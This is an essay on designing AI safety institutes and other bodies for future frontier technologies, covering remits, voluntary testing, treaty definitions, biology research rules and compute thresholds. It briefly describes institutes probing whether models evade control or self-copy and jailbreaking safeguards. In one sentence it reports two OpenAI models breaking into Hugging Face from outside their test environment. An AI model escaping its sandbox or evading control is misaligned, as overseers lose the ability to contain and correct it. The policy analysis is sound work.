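# Designing AI safety institutions to handle whatever frontier technology comes next

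## What AI safety institutes do and what "technology-agnostic" means

An AI safety institute is a government technical body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Ten countries besides Britain now have a body of this kind, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Almost all of these bodies' work concerns AI, and mostly large general-purpose models, which learn from vast quantities of text and other data and can then write, program and answer questions on nearly any subject. But AI keeps changing, and the next dangerous technology may not be AI. This raises the question of whether governments should design these bodies, and the tests they run, for technologies that nobody has yet specified. People usually call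 such a design "technology-agnostic", meaning not tied to one technology, but they use the term loosely.

### The institutes and their work

The UK institute began as a taskforce, which ministers announced in April 2023 to concentrate government work on the most advanced models. They turned it into an institute around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November (Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). According to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), companies had until then only briefed officials about the risks of their own models, but those at Bletchley committed to independent testing. During the same summit, the US Department of Commerce announced a US institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards (*Department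 of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). Japan followed in February 2024.

Both founding governments have since renamed their institutes. The UK's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US institute became CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Britain coordinates an international network whose ten members, including Kenya, South Korea and the European Union, compare methods. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

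The UK institute's mission, set out by the government in the founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three functions were evaluating advanced systems, doing foundational research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Evaluation means testing what a system can do and how it behaves, and Araujo and colleagues describe it as central to the US and Japanese institutes as well. The US institute, which sits inside a standards agency, also helps industry write voluntary standards, while the Japanese institute planned to adopt tests that others had developed and to do no research and development of its own.

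A typical test starts when a developer gives the institute's staff access to a model before its release. The staff set the model tasks that an attacker might want done, such as breaking into a computer system, and ask it questions that would normally need a trained chemist or biologist to answer. They try to write prompts that get past its safeguards. They also give it a goal and let it act alone for a while, to see whether people could still control it. The findings go to the developer and to officials. In September 2026, the minister for AI reported one such finding to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The update reported that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend.

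The UK government wrote at the outset that the institute would not declare any system "safe", would take no responsibility for decisions to release one, and might not be able to find the limits of what a system can do.

### Why most institutes cannot compel anyone

Companies take part in this work voluntarily. The UK institute has no legal right to see a model, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the American arrangement as voluntary agreements with developers.

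The institutes' lack of regulatory powers was partly a choice. Araujo and colleagues argue that without these powers, institutes could stay small, hire specialists, move quickly, and avoid the procedures and political fights that come with authority over an industry. They also suspect that being part of government gave the institutes some leverage anyway, since a company's refusal to cooperate may prompt stricter rules later.

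That leverage looked weaker in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them. The administration then reversed course, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A model can reach the public in that time, and the UK institute had no legal means of objecting.

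The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public testers disagree about a model's safety. It identified ten gaps in British arrangements, including no statutory right of access and no power to halt deployment.

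The European Union's AI Office is the main exception. It does much of what an institute does, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act, and its powers over the providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists these powers by article: the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (92), order corrective measures (93) and impose fines (101). Fines can reach 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models the Act classes as a systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

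The power to compel probably makes a body less flexible. A regulator can use its powers only on things its statute covers, so someone has to show that something new counts as a "general-purpose AI model" before the AI Office can demand anything about it. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can examine something unfamiliar as soon as its owner agrees, but it has to stop when the owner or the owner's government says so.

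### The next kind of AI, and technologies that are not AI

Calls for a "future-proof" institute tend to conflate whether it can handle the next kind of AI with whether it should handle technologies other than AI.

There is already some fairly encouraging evidence that an institute can adapt to the next kind of AI. In 2023 the UK government told its institute to cover the most advanced current capabilities "and any future developments". The typical product was then a chatbot that answered one message at a time, but by 2026 it was an agent, a model that uses software tools to work towards a goal for hours or days. The founding paper had already listed loss of control as something to test for, and the AI Security Institute now studies whether systems can conduct AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them. Measuring how long a task a model can finish, as in the figures Narayan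 gave Parliament, suits an agent much better than a quiz does.

Still, this change was easy to adapt to. Agents run on the same general-purpose models, largely from the same few companies, so the access agreements and much of the testing software still worked. A model that a university laboratory trains on genetic sequences to design proteins would be harder to test. It is certainly AI, so an institute could have clear permission to examine it, but no practical way of doing so. The laboratory may never have heard of the institute, and tests made up of typed questions don't work on a model that cannot hold a conversation.

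Most institutes have no permission to work on technologies outside AI. If a research group found a cheap new way to build viruses from scratch without using AI, the possible harm might be just what the biologists at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about, but the institute's mission is to inform governments about "the risks posed by advanced AI". Ministers would have to change its instructions, which would be more than a formality. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think that even a much smaller step, helping British firms become trusted testers of AI, would need a deliberate political decision to widen the mandate.

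Whether ministers *should* widen an institute's remit is a matter of judgement about focus, expertise and overlap with other agencies. Its record of keeping up with AI does not settle the question, because an institute could keep up with every development in AI and still be the wrong place to study viruses.

### Remits, definitions and tests

"Technology-agnostic" is also ambiguous in another way, since it can describe a body's remit, a legal definition or a test.

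A body's remit is the set of subjects it is instructed to deal with. The Office of Technology Assessment, a former advisory body to the US Congress, had a technology-agnostic remit because it could study almost any technology that congressional committees asked about. The US institute's remit covers only what NIST now calls "SI systems" (SI is short for super intelligence).

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to hold germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever the method of production. The ban therefore covers a weapon made by assembling a virus from synthetic DNA, which nobody could do in 1972. The definition of frontier AI that governments adopted at Bletchley, in a declaration rather than a law, covers highly capable general-purpose models, and certain narrow ones, that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's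 most advanced models". This threshold rises as the technology improves, so the definition should stay current, but it will only ever cover AI.

A test is technology-agnostic if the same design can be used on different technologies. The UK founding paper proposed to find out whether a system can "meaningfully lower barriers for a human attacker". One way to do that is an uplift study, in which researchers give two groups of people the same task, let only one group use the tool, and compare the results. This method works whether the tool is a chatbot or a desktop machine that prints DNA, although the safety precautions and the expertise the researchers need would be very different. A bank of questions written for a language model couldn't be reused to test the DNA machine.

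Real institutions can have some of these properties without others. The UK institute's remit covers only AI, but it has at least one kind of test that would work for other technologies. The Office of Technology Assessment could study nearly any subject, but it did not test products. The Biological Weapons Convention has a broad definition but no inspectorate to check that states comply. Calling an institution technology-agnostic therefore tells us little unless we know in which respect, since a government can widen an institution's remit without giving it any new tests.

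### Four jobs when something new appears

Whatever its remit, an institution that hopes to handle an unfamiliar technology has to spot it, assess it, test it and bring about a response.

Spotting means noticing a development before it does damage. The UK institute's founders hoped that evaluations would also serve as an early warning system. Evaluations can do this for models that companies submit, but not for systems that nobody submits or for accidents inside a company. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, from outside their test environment. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office's new powers were still some weeks away, but a power to demand information is of little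 use when officials do not know there is something to ask about.

Assessment means working out what a newly noticed technology might do, to whom, and what a government could do about it. It relies more on reading, argument and expert judgement than on experiments. A partial example in AI is the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the UK institute hosted its secretariat. The governments asked for a synthesis of existing research on risks and ruled out policy recommendations, so comparing options for action was left to others.

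Testing replaces some of that judgement with measurement. It requires access to the technology, people who know how to handle it, and a standard of comparison. The institutes are strongest at testing, but that strength depends heavily on conditions particular to AI. A handful of companies make the leading models, and testers can run them on a computer. A new laboratory technique may be in use in dozens of universities, with no single owner to sign an agreement, and testing it realistically could be dangerous.

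Somebody with authority then has to act. A developer might repair a fault or delay a release, a minister might propose a law, or a regulator might order a product off the market. Most institutes can only inform these people. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. That is reasonable if the government has the power to act on a warning, but the committee says the British government mostly lacks that power.

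### The Collingridge dilemma

All four jobs face a problem of timing that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early years of the car, whose members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

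Collingridge advised decision-makers to expect mistakes and prefer choices they could correct later without too much difficulty or expense. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. One can accept most of this and still value forecasting, since even a rough warning may preserve an option that would otherwise disappear. But his argument counts against any design that depends on correctly predicting the next dangerous technology.

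Testing a model before release is an attempt to avoid both halves of the dilemma. The model exists, so staff can measure it, and the public does not yet depend on it, so the developer can still change it. This opportunity is short, and it ends completely when a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then keep a copy and nobody can recall it. For a technology outside AI, there may be no release date, only a series of papers and a growing number of people who know how to use it, so the testers would have to decide when to step in.

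## Choosing the remit: AI alone, a class of harm, or any frontier technology

If no government body is responsible for a technology, nobody in government is likely to step in early. The choice of remit therefore comes before most other design decisions. A government setting up or revising an AI safety institute has roughly three options. It can limit the institute to AI. It can give the institute a harm-based remit, covering one kind of harm, such as harm from mass-casualty weapons, whatever technology causes it. Or it can ask the institute to look at any frontier technology, meaning one at the edge of what is possible whose dangers people do not yet understand well.

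### Who defends each remit

The governments that run the institutes support the AI-only remit, but mostly take it for granted. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the American institute the industry's main government contact for testing "commercial AI systems" and did not discuss any other technology. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, gave a reason for the focus on AI in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Kyle (2025) argued that AI's most security-relevant abilities had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that policymakers needed scientific evidence about AI's worst risks.

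Harm-based remits already exist in British government. Kyle described the National Cyber Security Centre as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". It deals with attacks on computer systems, whether the attacker uses a language model or a stolen password. In his letter, Kyle also wrote that "a security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from". He meant only that the institute should test AI models from any country, open or closed, but the same sentence is a good argument for giving the institute a harm-based remit.

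The case for covering any frontier technology draws on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to speed up research so much that governments will face many new dangers in quick succession. Their examples include bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". They want people to start designing institutions early for new areas of governance, such as the rights of digital beings and property claims in space. This supports broad preparation, but it is not quite an argument for one broad body. None of the six preparations in their introduction is a single agency for all technologies, and a government could follow their advice by founding several bodies, each responsible for one technology or field of risk. The best-known precedent for a single broad body is the Office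 of Technology Assessment, which critics accused of duplicating other agencies' work.

### How the British and American remits have moved

Both founding governments gave their institutes AI-only remits and have kept them, but they have changed which AI harms the institutes examine.

When the UK government launched its institute, it promised to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament, he said the name better reflected the priorities the staff had "always focussed on", which were serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would deal with bias and freedom of speech.

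Kyle's claim of continuity is only partly right. He kept the work on loss of control, citing Bengio's international report, which warned that danger may come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But the government ruled out work on bias, which it had earlier promised to look at. Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, which extended the institute's work to crimes that police have dealt with for decades. After these changes, the institute still dealt only with AI.

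Lutnick made a comparable change in June 2025. In 2023 his department had said that the American institute would help researchers evaluate emerging AI risks and develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content. Lutnick left out content authentication and told the staff to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He kept voluntary standards and testing agreements. He also gave the institute duties concerning international rivalry: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, checking foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways in), and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

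Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the institute's "core mission" under a new name (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025) thought it shifted the focus from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition. Carson seems right that testing remained central, but Carvao also seems right that the purpose of the testing had changed.

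For technologies that do not exist yet, the word "demonstrable" probably matters more than the new name. The institute can sometimes demonstrate a risk itself by running a test, but staff who read the instruction strictly would put off anything that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous, which includes most new technologies.

The 2026 change was almost entirely one of wording. On 29 September, Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order uses SI to cover what federal law already defined as AI, meaning a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording.

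The order changed only the wording of the institute's duties. NIST now lists the same six duties that Lutnick announced in 2025, in the same sequence and nearly the same language. "SI" replaces "AI", and "NIST staff" replaces NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which Lutnick had named as a partner. NIST also relabelled older material. Its web page about AI, first published nine years before the order, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. The institute's technical work also continued. In November it used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for public comments on a draft about measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

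The main change in 2026 was in who supervised the staff, which a comparison of the lists of duties would not show. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed news of a plan to move three senior officials there. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press investigation which found that the institute's officials were reporting informally to a White House office, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

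The new term could still affect the institute's remit. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Outside government, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. If Congress adopted a similar definition, the institute's remit over "SI systems" could shrink to a few models, or to none, even if its list of duties stayed the same.

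Both institutes' remits currently have two conditions: the technology must be AI, and the harm should be serious and security-related. Ministers could create a harm-based remit by removing only the AI condition, but to cover any frontier technology they would have to loosen both.

### The case for a wide remit

The simplest argument for a wide remit is that the next danger may not be AI. The British and American lists of harms include only one of the destructive technologies that MacAskill and Moorhouse mention, biological weapons, and only where AI is involved. Governments have other specialists, including biosafety regulators and arms-control officials, so a wide remit helps only with technologies that none of them cover. But new technologies are especially likely to be among these, because nobody had them in mind when dividing up responsibilities.

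MacAskill and Moorhouse also use a model of research to argue that AI may bring many new technologies at once. They estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI contributes about as much as humans do, overall research effort should therefore grow far faster than it does today.

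Many discoveries need experiments and equipment as well as thinking, so the model combines cognitive work, C, with physical inputs, P, as C^0.7 × P^0.3. It then raises the result to the power 0.75 because extra effort brings diminishing returns. If physical inputs stay fixed, cognitive work has to rise about 80-fold to make technology advance ten times as fast, compared with about 22-fold if physical inputs did not matter.

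Keeping up that pace for a decade takes much more research effort, because advances get harder as technology improves. On conservative assumptions, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to rise 10,000-fold. They expect AI research capability to rise at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, and they conclude that a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

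They illustrate the effect on institutions by imagining the last century at ten times its actual speed. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. A government that waited for fission before founding a body to study it would have had less than seven months to authorise it, hire physicists and get a useful answer. Human deliberation and official timetables would not have sped up to match. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which must give 15 days' public notice of advisory meetings, a requirement that may have delayed the authorisation of a COVID-19 vaccine.

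Someone could accept this forecast and still prefer an AI-only institute. If AI causes the surge, the main thing to track is AI's ability to do research, and AI testers are best suited to track it. They might also learn which fields will advance first, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress where reasoning and simulation can replace slow experiments, as in computational biology. A single body might also struggle to handle ten new technologies at once, while separate bodies could work in parallel.

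Watching AI is useful for warning but less so for assessment. Officials who know that AI has become excellent at biology still do not know what a particular new laboratory technique can do, or who should find out. The worry about a queue matters only if the separate bodies would exist in time, which is uncertain.

### The case for a narrow remit

The best argument for limiting an institution to AI is that its staff can develop deeper skills. To test a model properly, they have to draw out abilities that it doesn't show at first, and their methods go out of date as models improve. People who divide their time between language models and gene editing will probably fall behind in both. Expertise in new technology in general is also hard to develop, because the right safeguards depend on how easily people can copy a technology, who profits from it and what else relies on it. Nobody can know these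 things before knowing what the technology is.

Much of the institutes' expertise concerns harms rather than software. A virologist who can judge whether a chatbot's advice would help someone grow a dangerous virus can also judge a laboratory method that does not involve AI. The UK institute already shares this sort of work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, when it assesses the scientific abilities of AI models. But this overlap supports a harm-based remit much better than an unlimited one, since the same virologist may know nothing about drone swarms.

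The need for developers' trust also favours specialisation. Kyle told Parliament that the institute's work was rooted in its partnerships with the leading AI companies. Companies can see what a specialised body is for, and some want it to do well. OpenAI, for example, urged policymakers to give the American institute more money and support, according to ABC News. A company might be less open with officials who could use what they learned to ask about its work in biology or robotics.

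A body with a wide remit could limit this problem by keeping a separate AI team with its own agreements and confidentiality rules. Nobody knows whether this would reassure companies, because no government has tried it with an AI safety institute. An AI-only body also carries a risk, because officials who deal with only one industry may come to see its problems the way its companies do.

A narrow remit also makes it clearer who is accountable. Because the UK institute deals with AI and a known group of harms, Kyle could tell Parliament in a few lines what it would not do and which teams would do that work instead. A harm-based institute would overlap with the National Cyber Security Centre on hacking and with the Home Office on crime, and after a failure each could say it had expected another to act. But a narrow remit makes accountability clear only for what falls inside it. If no agency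 is responsible for a dangerous technology, Parliament has no official to question about it, and ministers can truthfully say that every agency did its job.

Finally, a body responsible for everything may do nothing well. The American institute shows how stretched such a body can be. It already has six duties and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A government could partly address this by paying for a larger staff, but a minister can widen a remit with a sentence, while extra money has to be approved in a budget round, so the new duties may well come without it.

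### A break-even calculation

Most people would accept some part of each of these arguments but disagree about how likely a new technology is, how much an early start is worth, and how much the AI work would suffer. A small calculation with invented figures shows how these three quantities interact.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that a serious new technology appears outside AI, and that each month of earlier assessment is worth £10 million. Giving the institute a wide remit costs £5 million a year in extra spending. It also costs £7 million a year in lost depth, meaning the value of AI work that the staff now do worse or not at all. If it would take T months to found a new body, and a wide institute could start at once, then the average yearly gain from the wide remit is

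0.1 × T × £10 million = £T million.

The yearly cost is £12 million, so the wide remit pays only if founding a new body would take more than 12 months. More generally:

break-even delay in months = (extra spending + lost depth) ÷ (yearly chance × value of a month)

The UK institute provides a real delay for comparison. Ministers announced the original taskforce in April 2023, and the institute published its first test results, on five unnamed models, in May 2024. With that delay of about 13 months, the wide remit comes out ahead by £1 million a year. Counted from the announcement of the institute itself in November 2023, the delay is about six and a half months, and the wide remit loses £5.5 million.

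Counting from November 2023 makes new bodies look faster than they are, because the taskforce had already spent half a year hiring people and talking to companies. The count could arguably start even earlier than April, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and ministers took about five months to respond with a taskforce. An institute with a wide remit could have begun work during those months without waiting for ministers. The first results came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and counting from that release would put the wide remit ahead by £6 million.

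But the assumption that a wide institute could start at once is far too favourable to it, because its staff would still have to recruit specialists, get access to the technology and design tests. If that took five months, the wide remit would save only eight months of the 13-month delay and would lose £4 million a year. With the 18-month delay, it would save 13 months and come out barely ahead.

The other assumptions can reverse the result just as easily:

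| Change to the example | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Yearly chance of 5%, not 10% | 24 months |
| Yearly chance of 20% | 6 months |
| A month of earlier assessment worth £20m | 6 months |
| Lost depth of £1m a year | 6 months |
| Lost depth of £15m a year | 20 months |
| One new technology a year on average | 1.2 months |
| Value of a month and lost depth both ten times higher | 7.5 months |

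If new technologies came ten times as often, as they roughly would in MacAskill and Moorhouse's accelerated decade, there would be one a year on average. A wide remit would then be worthwhile even if founding a new body took only six weeks. People who find their forecast convincing therefore have a strong reason to want a wide remit, but the choice is much closer for those who don't.

Nobody knows how to estimate the value of a month. Early warning of a technique that could start a pandemic might be worth billions of pounds, in which case almost any delay would justify the wide remit. But AI might also cause a catastrophe, so anyone who raises the value of early warning should also raise the value of lost AI work. Multiplying both by ten lowers the break-even delay only to seven and a half months, so high stakes strengthen the case for a wide remit less than one might expect.

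How much depth an institute loses by taking on a new duty also depends on its size. A duty costing £5 million would equal less than a tenth of the British institute's budget but more than half of the American one's. Without extra funding, the British institute could probably absorb the work, while the American one would have to give up much of its current work.

A more modest arrangement does better in most versions of the example. Suppose ministers kept the institute's remit on AI but let its staff spend £1 million a year on quick first looks at unfamiliar technologies, at a further cost of £1 million in lost depth. This would cover its costs if it saved two months. The staff could not replace a specialist body, but they could tell ministers sooner that one was needed. That decision took about five months for AI, and saving those months would leave the arrangement £3 million a year ahead.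 The full wide remit does better only if the delay is counted from ChatGPT's release and set-up takes no time, or if new technologies arrive much more often than once a decade.

Ministers would still have to word the permission to cover technologies that nobody has named yet, but narrowly enough that a £1 million sideline did not grow into the £5 million remit they had rejected.

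## Writing definitions and triggers that outlast the technology

A permission or law meant to cover technologies that nobody has named yet has to describe them through a trigger, the condition that brings a system, project or company under a rule. Legislators mostly use four kinds of trigger.

A list names the things a rule covers, such as particular pathogens, chemicals or laboratory techniques. A measurable stand-in is a number that tends to go with danger and is easier to check than danger itself. The main example in AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A purpose or outcome trigger depends on what someone intends to do or what the work could cause. A company trigger depends on who does the work, and usually on how much they earn or spend.

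| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How it ages | Certainty for those who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | Known dangers, whoever handles them | Anything new, or anything the drafters left off | Badly, since each new item needs a fresh decision | High: look at the list |
| Stand-in | Everything above the number, even if nobody has examined it | Dangerous things with a low number | Drifts as the technology becomes bigger and more efficient | High: do the count |
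| Purpose or outcome | Old and new ways of causing the same harm | Work whose purpose or effects nobody can tell in advance | Slowly | Low: someone has to judge |
| Company | Everything a large firm does, including work it never releases | Small firms, universities and criminals | Well, while the same firms lead the field | High: read the accounts |

Most rules combine two or more of these, and some combinations have lasted much better than others.

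### Purpose and lists in the weapons treaties

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in all types and quantities that have no peaceful justification (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The treaty contains no list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call a rule that bans things by their purpose, whatever their type or origin, a general-purpose criterion.

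The words about types and quantities give outsiders something to check besides intentions. A laboratory testing an anthrax vaccine can easily justify a small stock of the bacterium but would struggle to justify a tonne.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses a similar criterion. Under Article II, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. The treaty also has three schedules of named chemicals, which inspectors use for verification. They determine which chemicals are subject to routine declarations and inspections. A chemical intended as a weapon counts as one even if it appears in no schedule, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the treaty defines weapons this way so that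 it will also cover chemicals people develop in future.

Chlorine shows why a list alone would not have been enough. No schedule includes it, and industry uses so much of it that routinely inspecting every user would be impractical. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* notes that attackers have used chlorine as a weapon in recent years, and the purpose criterion makes that illegal.

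The nerve agents known as Novichok show how slowly a list can change. Soviet chemists developed them during the Cold War, but governments did not add them to the schedules until November 2019, according to Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. That was more than a year after someone used Novichok to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. Russia objected at first and agreed only after other states accepted some additions it had proposed. It was the first change to the schedules in the treaty's 22 years. But the delay affected only the routine checks, because using Novichok to kill people had been illegal throughout.

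The weakness of a purpose criterion is that people argue about the permitted purposes instead. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits law enforcement as a purpose but does not mention chemicals that knock people out by acting on the central nervous system, so it was unclear whether police could spray them into a building. Member states did not settle this until December 2021, when they voted that such spraying does not count as law enforcement.

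Purpose is also hard to prove. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran an enormous secret weapons programme for well over a decade. The convention's definition covered all of it, but nobody had the means to check whether the Soviet Union was complying.

### From a list of pathogens to a list of outcomes

The United States recently made a similar move from lists towards outcomes in its rules for risky biology research. The 2014 rules applied only to scientists working with any of 15 named pathogens, as The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* reported. Those scientists had to consider whether an experiment could have one of seven effects, such as making the pathogen spread more easily. A 2024 revision widened the list and added a category for pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

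In July 2026 the White House dropped the list. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research with any biological agent. Research falls into this category if it could have serious consequences for society and if it aims at, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

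- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it, or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resistant to drugs or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstructing an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

These are almost word for word the seven effects in the older rules. The government kept the outcomes, removed the list that had limited them, and replaced a review with a ban. Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still get federal money, but a new review body must first determine that the work stays outside the banned category.

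The new wording covers organisms that do not exist yet, which a list of existing pathogens could not include. One example is mirror organisms, microbes that scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The general wording probably covered them already, but the drafters also named them in a footnote. People who write broad definitions often add such examples because readers want to know whether the definition covers the case that already worries them.

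The ban still has gaps. It generally doesn't cover designing a new virus on a computer until someone plans to make the virus. It also applies only to federal funding, and according to another footnote, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

Researchers object mainly to the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology, or ASM (2026), complained that the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research is ambiguous while the penalties are high. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". His view carries some weight because he has long wanted stricter controls. He had given the 2024 version an A minus, and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer and more specific than earlier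 guidance.

The text largely supports the critics. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can spoil food, such as bread mould. Adapting a human virus to mice to test a vaccine changes which species it infects, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the policy covers a piece of work therefore depends almost entirely on whether the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantially negative effects on health, farming, the economy and so on, which is not much clearer. Its definition of "potential" is better. An outcome counts if relevant experts would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood, and does not count if they would think it possible but highly unlikely.

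A scientist who guesses wrong can lose current funding and up to five years of future federal life sciences funding. Even failing to recognise unexpected dangerous results can bring this penalty, so many scientists will avoid any work that might be near the line.

The policy already shows some sign of overreach. Officials paused 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order that led to it, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that paused work would stay paused until the agency had set its own detailed requirements. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue such guidance in one passage and 180 days in another.

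The government defends the new policy as an improvement on the old rules. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness agency, described those rules as "multiple, complex and subjective" and the new policy as a single clear standard. The new policy is a single standard, but it is hardly clear. A count by Godbold and colleagues, described in *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), is a better argument for judging research by outcomes. About 20,000 papers use the phrase "gain of function" in their title or abstract, and only 15 of them describe experiments that met the federal criteria for the dangerous kind. A rule based on the technique's name would have covered thousands of harmless studies. The count predates the July policy, so it does not measure how many studies the broader wording would cover.

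Separate American regulations still list the pathogens that laboratories may hold only with government approval. The result looks rather like the chemical treaty, since the government uses outcomes to decide what research to fund and a list to decide which laboratories to inspect.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Legislators had no list of dangerous AI models to start from, and any list they wrote would have been out of date by the time they finished it. Several used training compute as the trigger instead.

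| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models using mainly biological sequence data | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Signed in December 2025 |

Compute thresholds are attractive because they give developers certainty. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that developers reserve their computers long before training starts, so they know in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Under the EU's rules, they then have two weeks to notify the AI Office. This duty applies even if no one agrees on what makes a model dangerous.

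The EU threshold is only a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. A company can try to rebut this by showing what its model can and cannot do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users or the model's access to tools. Officials can therefore decide ordinary cases with little effort by using the number, and use their judgement on the rest.

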